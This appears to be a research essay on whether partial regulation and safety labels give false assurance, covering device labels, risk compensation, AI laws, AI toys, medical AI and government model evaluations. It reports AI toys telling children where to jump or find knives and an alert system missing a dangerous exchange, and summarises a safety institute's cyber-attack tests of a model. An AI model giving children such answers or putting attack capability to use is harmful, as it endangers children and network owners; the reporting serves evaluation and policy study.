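Experiments show that security labels affect which products shoppers choose. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, published in PLOS ONE, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between imaginary devices that differed in price, features and security label, and used their choices to estimate how much each mattered. People were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they would pay as much for security as for better features.

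The exception could be a problem for graded schemes. A device with a low grade has met some standard, which an unlabelled device may not have. If a low grade doesn't make shoppers more likely to choose a device, its maker has little reason to display the grade. Shoppers might even take a low grade as a warning and prefer a product that nobody has assessed, which would resemble the implied truth effect.

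In a trial with nearly 6,000 people, the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government also found that labels had a large effect, increasing the share who chose a device by 13 to 19 percentage points.

These results do not show that people misunderstood the labels. One shopper may think a label means a camera has passed a basic test, and another may think it means nobody can hack the camera. Both will probably choose the labelled camera, but only the second has false assurance.

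Johnson and colleagues collected written comments, which suggested that the labels had not given people a false sense of security. This is only weak evidence against the worry, because someone who has never considered whether a security label covers privacy is unlikely to mention it in a comment. Questions about specific protections, like those in the bitcoin experiment, are better at uncovering such mistakes.

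In *Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?* (2024), Chen, Shu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested understanding more directly by showing 518 buyers of connected devices labels with different amounts of detail. Participants preferred the two more detailed labels, used them correctly, and were particularly interested in privacy information. This counts against putting only a mark and a QR code on the package, which is what the FCC's order requires. A short lesson helped people understand what the code was for, but had only a modest effect on whether they scanned it. Many shoppers may therefore see the mark without seeing the details that limit it.

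Putting those details on the label can confuse people in other ways. The FCC cites research for the British government in which an expiry date confused consumers, and an Australian government study in which people thought the device would stop working on that date. The FCC decided against an expiry date and instead put the date when the maker's security support ends in the online record. Shoppers who don't scan the code avoid that confusion but don't learn when the updates stop.

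The experiments are good evidence that labels influence choices, but weaker evidence about what people think the labels leave out. They do not establish whether device labels cause much false assurance. The comments in the PLOS ONE study are a reason not to assume that they do, but the confusion over expiry dates suggests that buyers may misunderstand the labels.

### A better test of device labels

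A better experiment would show some people a camera with the label and others the same camera without it, then ask both groups whether specific statements about the camera were true. The statements could include:

- A laboratory tested this model before it went on sale.
- The maker may not share recordings with other companies.
- The camera has no known security flaws.
- The maker will provide security updates for the next five years.

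Participants should also be able to answer "don't know" and to say how confident they are. The researchers would compare the answers with the scheme's rules and the camera's record. If the label made more people confident that the maker could not share recordings, it would have caused false assurance about privacy. More people believing that a laboratory had tested the camera would show only that they had understood the label.

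The experiment should also include an unlabelled camera on the same shelf. Because the scheme is voluntary, the missing label could mean that the camera failed or that its maker never applied. Researchers could ask participants whether the camera had to pass a security test before it went on sale, and compare their answers with those of people who saw a shelf with no labels. If seeing labels on other cameras made people more likely to say yes, partial labelling would have given them false assurance about the unlabelled one.

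Measuring adverse selection would require testing the devices themselves. Once the mark is in use, an independent laboratory could buy similar products with and without it, test them for the same weaknesses and compare failure rates, much as Edelman did for websites. The laboratory would need to test for weaknesses the scheme covers and report any others separately. Otherwise, the makers could object, as TRUSTe did, that the mark never promised protection against those other weaknesses.

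## Whether misplaced trust makes people less careful and lawmakers less active

A false belief about regulation does harm only if it changes what somebody does. A shopper who wrongly thinks the FDA approved a fish oil is not harmed by the mistake if they would have taken the same dose anyway. But people who feel protected may take fewer precautions, and voters and politicians who think a problem is already being handled may stop asking for stronger rules. Researchers have studied the effect on precautions for half a century, mostly with cars and household products. There is much less evidence on lawmakers, and nobody seems to have measured either effect directly for AI.

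### Risk compensation on the road

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to safety devices by driving more dangerously, a response researchers call risk compensation. Engineering studies had implied that annual road deaths in the United States would be 20 per cent higher without the legally required devices. Peltzman looked for this benefit in national death statistics, asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without seat belts. The assistant found no benefit, as Peltzman and Strong recount in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*.

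Peltzman argued that drivers want to go fast but fear getting hurt, so when a seat belt makes a crash less dangerous for them, they drive faster. In his figures, fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died, so total deaths did not fall. Non-fatal accidents also increased.

People can take more risks because of a safety measure without being mistaken about how well it works. A driver may know exactly how much a seat belt helps and choose to drive faster because of it, to get home sooner. A driver with false assurance makes the same choice but lacks the protection that made the risk seem worth taking.

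Pedestrian deaths are a good test of whether seat belts make drivers reckless, because belts don't directly protect pedestrians. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that Peltzman had used unsuitable death rates and had not properly accounted for whether cars or motorcycles were involved. Robertson concluded that regulation had reduced deaths overall and left pedestrian deaths unchanged. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that driver behavior offset little or none of the safety benefit. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the benefits of the devices were much larger.

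Seat-belt laws provide a longer record. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the US road safety agency had estimated, and found no significant evidence that drivers compensated by taking more risks. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data, which had ended in 1997, to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among people in vehicles. The main estimates showed no change in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside. But when the study gave more weight to populous states, three of four estimates showed more of these deaths after a state moved from a weaker belt law to a stronger one, so the laws may still have led some drivers to take more risks.

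National and state totals cannot show which drivers bought the safer cars. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering's *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006) therefore studied 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag and 270 who switched to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, although engineers had expected early airbags to make injury 20 per cent less likely.

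Winston and colleagues infer that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips, but they had no data on speed. Only 16 of the 646 accidents in their original sample caused an evident injury or worse, so the study could easily have missed a 20 per cent improvement. Winston and colleagues also note that most earlier tests had found that drivers gave up some of the safety benefit. The dispute is mainly about how much they give up, and Peltzman's estimate that they give up nearly all of it is at the extreme.

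### Medicine caps and the lulling effect

Medicine caps are closer to false assurance, because parents may have thought the caps did more than they did. In 1972 the FDA began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that the caps had lulled parents into taking less care. Viscusi (1985), in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, found no downward shift in poisoning rates after the caps arrived, even for the products that had them. Poisonings from related products without the caps increased.

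Viscusi attributed this partly to parents who left the caps off and partly to a wider loss of caution. Only some of this behaviour involves false assurance. A parent who leaves an ordinary bottle within reach because medicines now seem childproof is mistaken about the risk, but one who leaves a cap off because it is hard to open may not be. Viscusi also acknowledged that it was impossible to separate the caps' exact effect from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

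Emergency-room figures are more favourable to the caps. CDC's *Unintentional Poisoning Among Young Children* (1983), from the US public health agency, gives the rate of visits by children under 5 who had swallowed something harmful:

| Product swallowed | Visits per 1,000 children, 1974 | Visits per 1,000 children, 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the packaging rules | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Not covered | 3.2 | 3.3 |

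The rate for covered products fell by 31 per cent, while the rate for other products hardly changed. A strong lulling effect should have caused a clearer rise in the rate for other products. But the figures start two years after the aspirin rule, so they would not show an immediate rise.

They also cannot show what would have happened without the rules. Child deaths from poisoning fell from 216 in 1972 to 55 in 1981, according to CPSC's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972–2018*. If homes were becoming safer for other reasons, poisonings from products the rules didn't cover should have fallen too, so a flat rate could hide some lulling. Viscusi also asked whether poisonings fell faster after the caps were introduced, and comparing two later years cannot answer that.

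Cigarette lighters gave a more encouraging result. *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions* (Viscusi and Cavallo, 1994) reported that 200 trial participants thought child-resistant lighters were safer than ordinary ones, but found no clear evidence that they overestimated the improvement. In accompanying tests, 38 per cent of children could work an ordinary lighter, compared with 5 per cent for the child-resistant one. Viscusi and Cavallo concluded that the design would prevent many more injuries than any loss of care would cause. The United States made such lighters compulsory in 1994, and injuries among children under 5 then fell by 71 per cent relative to the trend for adults.

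Whether protection makes people less careful seems to depend on the setting. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some people feared that face masks would make the public careless about keeping their distance. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against this. People kept less distance from someone in a mask in 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, but kept the same distance or more in 5 of 6 field experiments.

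One of the laboratory experiments also measured how far apart people stood when masks were not a factor. Participants stood about this far from people in masks and further from people without them. The difference may therefore reflect extra caution around unmasked people rather than carelessness around masked ones, much as an approval mark should make shoppers warier of unmarked products.

Mask orders may still have changed other behaviour. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) found from phone location data that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more. The researchers could not tell whether transmission rose or fell overall.

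### When less care outweighs the protection

A safety measure does net harm when people's reduced care causes more harm than the measure directly prevents. Suppose that some medicines cause 100 poisonings a year, and that safety caps would prevent 40 per cent of them if parents stayed as careful as before. If parents become less careful and this raises poisonings by 20 per cent, the new total is 100 × 0.6 × 1.2 = 72, so the caps still prevent 28 poisonings. The caps would do net harm only if the loss of care raised poisonings by more than about 67 per cent.

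More generally, if a measure prevents a share g of the harm and reduced care raises what remains by a share k, the measure does net harm when:

(1 − g)(1 + k) > 1

For products outside the rules, g is zero, so any loss of care does harm. Suppose that medicines without safety caps also cause 100 poisonings a year, and that parents relax about these just as much, raising the number to 120. The total for all medicines is then 192 instead of 200, so the caps are still worth having. But if the medicines without safety caps had caused 200 poisonings at first, the total would rise from 300 to 312, and the caps would do more harm than good.

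The result therefore depends on coverage. If covered products account for a share s of the original harm, and care falls equally for everything, the measure does net harm when:

(1 + k)(1 − sg) > 1

With the numbers above, this happens when the covered medicines account for less than about 42 per cent of poisonings. So partial regulation can do harm even when it works well on the products it covers.

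The assumption that people relax equally about everything is pessimistic. In the emergency-room figures, visits for covered products fell by 0.9 per 1,000 children and visits for other products rose by 0.1. Even if lulling caused all of that rise, the rise would offset only a ninth of the fall. But few studies have examined products outside the rules. Most research on risk compensation is about people who actually had a seat belt, an airbag or a mask, so it is better evidence on whether safety measures backfire than on whether partial regulation does.

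AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from an American think tank, argues that AI rules may give the public a false sense of security. It compares them to early laws that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of each car, and argues that people who relied on the flag had no need to learn how to behave around faster traffic. The post relies on this analogy and has no data on whether users check a chatbot's answers less often when they believe it is regulated.

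### Do weak rules make stronger ones less likely?

Campaigners for a strong AI law may worry that a weak one will make the strong one harder to pass. In the forum essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026), who supports a global ban on superintelligent AI, sums up the worry as "we already have these rules in place, why do we need more?"

The opposite argument is that weak rules help bring about stronger ones. A government cannot restrict advanced AI without knowing who can build it, so even a light monitoring requirement would be useful later. A standards body would settle who oversees the companies. Published safety tests and protection for whistleblowers could reveal alarming behaviour. Politicians who have passed one AI law may also find the next one easier to accept.

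Dickens looked for evidence on whether weak laws lead to strong ones and found it inconclusive. Strong laws followed weak ones in some cases but not in others, and where they did, growing public concern could have caused both. The most rigorous research Dickens found was a 1983 meta-analysis of the foot-in-the-door effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Its results were mixed and sometimes showed the opposite effect. It is also only loosely relevant, because a legislature doesn't make decisions the way one person responds to two requests. Dickens supports weak AI laws anyway, but would rather campaign for strong ones.

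Political scientists have better evidence that modest measures can reduce demand for strict ones, although it comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) ran experiments that told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation, but only when nearly all the companies in an industry had joined. Malhotra explained in an article for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) that firms may use such programmes to signal that they are already solving the problem.

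*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* distinguishes how much companies commit to ("depth") from how many take part ("breadth"). A shallow programme can reduce demand for regulation if it is broad. Partial regulation is often narrow, so people who know how little it covers will probably keep asking for more, but people who think it covers nearly everyone might not. False assurance could then weaken political pressure for regulation as well as make people less careful, but the experiments did not test what happens when people overestimate participation.

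A weak law may also work differently from a voluntary programme, because it can create an agency whose staff notice gaps and ask for more powers. The experiments measured what people wanted, not which laws passed. Replacing regulation with voluntary action does not always harm the public. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* points out that self-regulation can reduce transaction costs, so it may sometimes be better.

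### Public demand for AI rules

Surveys show how much regulation of AI people want, but not whether existing rules make them want less. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment in seven countries in which participants, on average, preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. But Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and participants in India and South Africa had no significant preference.

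People who considered AI a high risk were also more supportive of regulating it. If weak rules made AI seem less risky, they might therefore weaken support for stronger ones. This is only a correlation, however, and trust in technology firms had no significant association with support. In the bitcoin experiment, too, being told that cryptoassets were regulated did not significantly reduce demand for more regulation. (Companies might also cut their own safety spending under weak rules, but that would not require the public to believe anything false.)

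People can be satisfied with the rules on AI only if they think some exist. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that public knowledge of measures such as the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, is limited. People who have never heard of the act may still assume that the law requires AI companies to test their products, just as many shoppers assume it requires testing of supplements. Knowing about the rules does not necessarily reassure people, since some who support legal limits on AI in principle think current efforts are inadequate.

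## How AI laws that cover some systems affect the image of the rest

Someone who assumes the law makes AI companies test their products may be right or wrong, depending on the product, the place and the date. In the European Union, software that ranks job applicants will have to meet strict requirements before it goes on sale, but only from December 2027.

### What the European rules cover now

The European Commission describes four levels of risk under the AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024. The act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts strict obligations on "high-risk" systems, including recruitment software and credit scoring. People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot. The remaining systems, which the Commission calls the vast majority of AI in use, face no rules under the act. In *Risk levels*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur,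 gives spam filters, product suggestions and customer service chatbots as examples of systems with no rules or minimal ones.

Makers of general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products, have a separate set of duties. All of them must follow rules on matters such as transparency and copyright. Only those whose models may pose "systemic" risks, because the models are very capable or widely used, must also assess and reduce those risks.

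Most of these rules now apply. Eight bans took effect in February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, and the disclosure rules in August 2026. A ninth ban, on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

The high-risk rules are the large exception. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The rules are now due to apply on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. A job applicant who read about the original law but missed the amendment could easily believe that these protections already apply.

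Even after those dates, the rules will not cover every high-risk system on sale. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and selling one unit before then also exempts later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. If one company launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and a competitor launches a similar one in January 2028, an employer comparing them in 2029 may find that only the second had to meet the requirements. Software makers change their products often, so many products may lose the exemption quickly, but a buyer would need to know a product's history to tell.

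### American laws on the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models, such as the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also targets the largest developers. Neither law requires a regulator to approve a model before release.

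A small company can build a homework app on one of these models without taking on the large developer's duties. The developer may comply fully with both laws while the app gives a distressed child bad advice, because the laws do not address that kind of risk.

Congress has done less. A selective list by the law firm Steptoe (2026) showed one enacted federal AI law at the start of August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, on intimate images published without consent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes many bills but little progress towards enacting them. One bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would address both the safety of the most advanced models and whether federal rules should override state ones.

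A June 2026 executive order lets companies give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. Someone who knows only that officials see new models early might reasonably think they also approve them.

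| Rules | What they cover in December 2026 | A widely used system they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans | Nine practices, including social scoring | Recruitment software |
| EU high-risk rules | Obligations not yet in force | Recruitment software, until at least December 2027 |
| EU disclosure rules | Chatbots and some AI-generated content | Spam filters |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Makers of these models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Product-suggestion software built for one shop |
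| California's SB 53 | Mainly the largest developers, on catastrophic risk | Homework apps from small companies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force; the largest developers from January 2027 | Diet and sleep apps from small companies |
| US federal AI legislation | Intimate images published without consent | General-purpose chatbots |

Other laws still apply to the systems in the last column. A recruitment tool must not discriminate unlawfully, and an app's maker must not deceive its customers. But these laws mostly allow a product to go on sale without anyone checking it first.

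### Talking toys

AI toys show how much the rules for different risks can differ. Common Sense Media tested three of them, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, using accounts for children aged 6 to 13, and rated 27 per cent of the outputs as inappropriate. When a tester using an 8-year-old's account mentioned jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from, Miko 3 suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. In 2025, another toy, FoloToy's Kumma bear, told researchers from US PIRG Education Fund where to find knives and matches.

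Tests for lead would not catch these answers, and neither would the privacy rules that toy makers cite to reassure parents. Under COPPA, the US law on children's data, the Federal Trade Commission can approve private programmes that certify companies' compliance and may give them a seal. One of these programmes is called kidSAFE, and a parent could easily take the name as a promise about what a toy will say. Some website visitors may have made the same mistake about the TRUSTe seal, though nobody appears to have tested whether parents misread kidSAFE this way.

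Age labels can also mislead. Some of the toys Common Sense Media reviewed were labeled 13+, although their advertising showed children aged 3 to 8. US law requires independent testing only of products designed mainly for children aged 12 or under. A 13+ label does not by itself exempt a toy, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission also considers how the maker markets it. But a parent who sees a cuddly toy in a shop has little reason to suspect that its maker might treat it as a product for teenagers.

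### Alerts that parents may take as a check

Some toys come with their own safety check, an app that shows parents what their child discussed and warns them about worrying conversations. In one test, one of these toys, Bondu, responded appropriately to a series of statements about self-harm and flagged them for a parent. In a later exchange, it gave guidance about dangerous household chemicals, and the app showed no alert.

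A parent who had received the first alert would have good reason to think that the system worked. The lack of a second alert would then be falsely reassuring, like a missing warning on a news headline. Common Sense Media also found that some alerts arrived late and that the transcripts for parents left out words, so a parent who checked the transcript as a precaution could still miss something.

A toy without alerts gives parents less information but also less to misinterpret. Whether the alerts help overall depends on how many dangerous conversations they catch and how much they lead parents to listen less closely. The tests measured neither.

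### What parents seem to believe about toys

Common Sense Media's national poll of parents gives little sign that regulation has made them complacent. Seventy-four per cent were concerned that an AI toy might say something inappropriate, and 48 per cent were very or extremely concerned. Eighty-three per cent worried about data collection and 80 per cent about hacking.

If parents were relying on the law, we would expect them to worry less about the risks it covers. But they worried slightly more about the data a toy collects, which COPPA covers, than about what it says, which COPPA does not cover. Perhaps they have not heard of COPPA or do not trust it. They may also think a toy is more likely to record their child than to say something harmful, so the comparison is only weak evidence about whether regulation reassures them.

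About a quarter of parents in the poll did not report concern about inappropriate talk. Some may believe that an official has tested the toy's chatbot, while others may plan to sit with their child or never buy such a toy. The published results include no question about what testing parents think was done before the toy went on sale.

The European Union's high-risk AI rules will apply to toys from August 2028, which may give parents there more reason to expect that a toy's AI has been checked. The rules will cover a toy with a chatbot only if the AI is a safety component and the toy is of a kind that requires an outside assessment. The EU narrowed the first condition in July 2026 by explaining that AI which only assists users or adds convenience has no safety function.

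A storytelling chatbot seems to fall on the unregulated side of that line. But the definition also includes components whose failure would endanger someone's health, and a regulator could argue that a toy that tells a child to jump off a roof has failed in this way. Until regulators or courts decide, the headline claim that the AI Act covers toys will be true of some toys and doubtful for others.

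### Health software inside and outside approval

Medical AI can be much more tightly controlled. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the limits in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

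"Doctors review the AI's prescriptions" would therefore mean something different for each group of patients. A doctor approves the 50th patient's treatment before it starts, but the 300th patient may already be using the treatment when a doctor reviews it, and the 600th patient's treatment may not be individually reviewed at all. A patient who joins late could read an early news story correctly and still overestimate the protection.

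The approval also covers only this system and this task. Someone with a rash can instead describe it to a general-purpose chatbot, which may suggest a treatment with none of Utah's safeguards. People who hear that a state trusts AI to prescribe may conclude that AI in general is good enough at medicine, or that the authorities must be checking the other products too.

A company's claims about its software help determine whether the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The FDA regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease, but in 2016 Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. An app that promises better sleep habits can therefore avoid device regulation, while one that promises to treat insomnia may need FDA clearance. Food supplement makers work with a similar distinction, which many shoppers miss.

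App stores place reviewed and unreviewed health apps side by side, as pharmacies do with medicines and supplements, so people may assume that somebody approved them all.

The comparison with supplements is only an analogy, and the effect is probably weaker for AI. A supplement capsule looks like a medicine, but a general chatbot doesn't look like a medical product, even when someone asks it about a rash. Approving some medical AI could even make people warier of the rest, which is what an approval mark should do. No published study seems to have measured whether approving one medical AI system changes what people believe about the checks on others, so this spillover is only a possibility.

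### Does the public think AI is regulated?

Surveys by the Pew Research Center and the Annenberg Public Policy Center in 2026 found that Americans had little confidence in the regulation of AI. This counts against a general halo effect, in which a few well-publicised laws convince most people that the government has AI under control.

People with little confidence in AI regulation can still be falsely assured about a particular product. They can think the government is doing a poor job on AI but assume that a toy in a shop, or an app that gives medical advice, must have passed some kind of test. They may also believe that official tests exist but are not strict enough, and so express low confidence while overestimating how much checking takes place. Similarly, some supplement shoppers distrusted health claims but trusted the law on labels.

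No published survey appears to have asked a representative group of people which checks they think apply to specific AI products, so the evidence does not show how common this kind of false assurance is.

Such a survey would be fairly easy to run, but its correct answers would change with the law. These are the answers for a survey in the European Union, assuming that the current timetable holds:

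| Statement | December 2026 | December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots generally have to make clear that they are machines | True | True |
| The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to a newly launched recruitment tool | False | True |
| They apply to every recruitment tool a private employer can buy | False | False, because of the exemption for older designs |
| The AI Act requires a safety check on AI in an ordinary video game | False | False |

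Someone who says that the high-risk rules apply to new recruitment tools is falsely assured in 2026 but could be right two years later. Researchers who repeated the survey then would need to avoid counting a newly correct answer as an improvement in public understanding, because the person's belief would not have changed.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Partial regulation can also affect how safe products are, even if nobody misunderstands it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how a rule that applies only to companies adapting an AI model can lead to a less safe product.

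In their model, one firm develops a general-purpose AI system, and a second, specialist firm adapts it for a particular use, such as screening patients. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms, and the firms agree how to split the revenue. The developer then decides how much safety to build in, and the specialist decides how much to add. If either firm walks away, neither earns anything.

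In the simplest version, safety is the product's only quality, and safer products earn more. If the developer contributes an amount of safety a and the specialist adds b, total safety is a + b, and the profits are:

Developer: d × r × (a + b) − c₁ × a²

Specialist: (1 − d) × r × (a + b) − c₂ × b²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, d is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₁ and c₂ set how expensive safety is for each firm. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

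If r, c₁ and c₂ all equal 1 and the firms share revenue equally, each firm does best by contributing 0.25, for a total safety of 0.50. If the regulator then requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing, knowing that the specialist has to supply the full 0.49. The developer loses a little revenue but saves the whole cost of its safety work. Total safety drops from 0.50 to 0.49.

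A lower minimum can do more damage. If the minimum is 0.38, the developer still profits by leaving all the work to the specialist, and safety falls to 0.38. Below 0.375, leaving all the work to the specialist would lose the developer too much revenue, so it doesn't change its behavior and the rule has no effect.

| Minimum safety | Developer contributes | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
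|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38, for the specialist only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49, for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

These figures are for a fixed, equal revenue split. In their own example, Laufer and colleagues let the firms renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the rule. With a minimum of 0.49, the developer then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and contributes 0.245, while the specialist only breaks even. Safety again ends at 0.49.

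They also prove that this can happen however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets some. If the regulator sets the minimum just below the level the firms would have reached anyway, the developer loses almost no revenue by letting safety fall to the minimum but saves substantial costs. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer receives a larger share of the revenue.

### When regulation helps in the model

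A minimum safety standard higher than the firms would meet voluntarily cannot backfire in this way, because any product that meets it is safer than before. A "weak" rule here therefore means one that requires less safety than the market already provides.

Rules for both firms can do better still. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both firms earn more. The firms do not reach this result on their own, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the extra revenue. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist acts last and would profit from breaking its promise. Regulation makes the promise binding, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for rules.

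The effect also appears when products differ in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of this game and found that rules backfired when they were slightly too weak and applied mainly to the specialist. In another example, one developer supplied three specialists, and a safety minimum for the specialists alone made two of the products less safe. Adding a minimum for the developer prevented this.

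This is theory, and the paper has no data on whether AI developers behave this way. The model assumes that every firm obeys the rules and that a single number can describe safety. It also assumes that revenue depends on the product's actual safety, so false assurance does not affect the result.

Current AI laws don't closely match the harmful case either. In Europe, makers of general-purpose models already have duties, while most of the strict duties for specialists have been postponed. SB 53 also starts with the developer. But these laws deal largely with severe risks from powerful models, and a developer could comply while leaving it to a toy company to keep conversations suitable for children. For that risk, a weak rule on toys alone would come closer to the harmful case.

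A developer usually sells the same model to many companies, and under partial regulation only some of them may face a minimum safety standard. If most of its customers are unregulated, the developer has less reason to cut its own safety work, because their products would get worse and it would lose revenue. But if it cuts the work anyway, the regulated products will still meet their minimum, while the unregulated ones will become less safe, with no rule requiring anyone to make up the difference. Customers might then assume that safety rules for medical chatbots had also made homework apps safer, when the rules had in fact made those apps less safe.

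## What AI evaluations and safety institutes establish, and what people take from them

Governments test some AI models that they have no power to keep off the market. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated more than 30 advanced models in its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American equivalent, part of the Commerce Department, works through voluntary agreements with developers. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). People who hear that one of these institutes tested a model may assume that the institute also approved it, but neither institute approves models.

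### One test from start to finish

Anthropic, an American AI company, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public, saying it was too powerful. Later that month AISI published its own test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI later described this as pre-deployment testing. It did not say who chose the version it tested or how long it had access, but it could test only what Anthropic provided.

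The published tests covered one risk, the model's use in cyber-attacks. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the target network. Some tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Other tests simulated a whole attack. "The Last Ones" involves 32 steps to take over a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and AISI expected better results with a higher limit.

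The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI wrote that it therefore "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

The model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part that uses ordinary computer systems. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

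These results were alarming, but AISI did not name a score that should have stopped a release, and it announced no consequences for Anthropic. It advised organisations to install security updates, control who can use their systems and keep thorough logs. Anthropic had already restricted the model, and AISI did not say whether its tests had influenced that decision.

Journalists drew different lessons from the report. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* emphasised that the model had completed a 32-step attack. Quinn, on the technology news site Digit, emphasised that AISI could not tell whether the model threatened well-defended systems, and concluded that the question was still open. Neither article treated the test as a sign that the model was safe.

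A published result like this one works as a warning and, as with the news headlines, could make people think better of models that have no warning. They would have little reason to, because until December 2025 AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. A model without a public warning may have done badly in a test the public never heard about.

### How "tested" becomes "safe"

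Each statement on the left could be true of an AI model. The conclusion on the right does not follow from it.

| True statement | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|
| An institute tested whether the model can hack computers | The model is safe for children to talk to |
| An institute tested the April version | The May version can do no more than the April one |
| An institute tested the model | It also tested the phone assistant that another company built on the model |
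| The largest developers let the government test their models | All developers do |
| The testers found no problem | There is no problem |

The American institute concentrates on risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the standards agency that houses it. A model could do well in all of those tests and still tell a child where to find matches. AISI's research is broader and has included how chatbots inform voters and how often they flatter users, but AISI doesn't run every test on every model.

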